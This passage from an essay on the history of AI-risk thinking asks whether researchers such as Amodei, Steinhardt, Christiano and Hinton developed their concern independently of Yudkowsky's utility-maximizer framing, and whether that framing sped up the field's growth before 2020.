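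It is not clear how worried Amodei was in 2013, which is a problem for the first premise. In MIRI's published transcript, he doubted that an AI with opaque learned parts would necessarily be dangerous, since it could probably understand those parts and their limits. He also suggested that safety might go along with the AI actually working. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but could work without being safe. In 2017 Amodei described a worry about complicated goals that does not require a utility function, but he voiced it only after hearing Yudkowsky's case in person.

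Steinhardt fits the third premise best, since he rejected decision theory as a framework but still took the problem of goals seriously. At the 2013 meeting he agreed with Yudkowsky that facts about the world "cannot tell you what values you should have", which is a reason for concern about any system that learns. But even he used Yudkowsky's vocabulary, agreeing that there was a real problem with the "meta-utility function", the rule a machine would use to work out what to value.

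Christiano had worked on MIRI's mathematics since about November 2012, so he is a poor example of someone who came to the subject from outside. He gave up the idea that AI would be an ideal agent but, by Taylor's account, kept many of the theorists' conclusions about how agents with goals behave.

None of the seven clearly reached the concern independently. Hibbard published his warning in 2001, before his dispute with Yudkowsky, but he did not bet on deep learning, and he too reasoned about a machine that maximizes reward. David Krueger became alarmed in 2012 when he saw what neural networks could do, but he may already have met the older arguments. Hinton's reasons in 2023 came largely from his own research, but by then the theorists' arguments had been public for many years and he had signed the 2015 letter.

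Some people, such as Steinhardt, were concerned about AI risk without adopting the strict utility-maximizer frame. The record doesn't show anyone who both bet on neural networks before 2020 and came to fear them without the influence of people who thought in terms of maximizers.

### Would the concern have spread anyway?

There is a good case that the field needed the frame. Before 2020 no AI system was capable enough to show what a powerful machine with the wrong goal would do, so anyone who feared one had to reason about machines that did not exist. Omohundro's chess robot let people do that in a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers who avoided the frame found it harder to argue that accidents could lead to extinction, and "Concrete Problems" did not make that argument. MIRI, LessWrong and Bostrom's book, which used the frame, also brought people and attention to the subject. Without the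 frame, Steinhardt and Amodei might have worked on reliable software and never thought much about catastrophe.

The opposing case is that the frame was only one way to express an older, simpler worry. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, 35 years before the Singularity Institute opened, and Legg's argument from sheer power depends on little more than that idea. The frame also failed to persuade many of the people who mattered most, including Bengio and Hinton, who were persuaded later by evidence from language models.

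That evidence came only in 2022 and 2023. It suggests that leading researchers would eventually have become worried without the frame, but not that they would have worried soon enough to found DeepMind's safety team, write "Concrete Problems" or test learning from human preferences before 2020. Good's warning had been in print for decades without producing a field of research. The frame probably made researchers worry some years earlier, even though the mathematics behind it never proved that AI would be dangerous.
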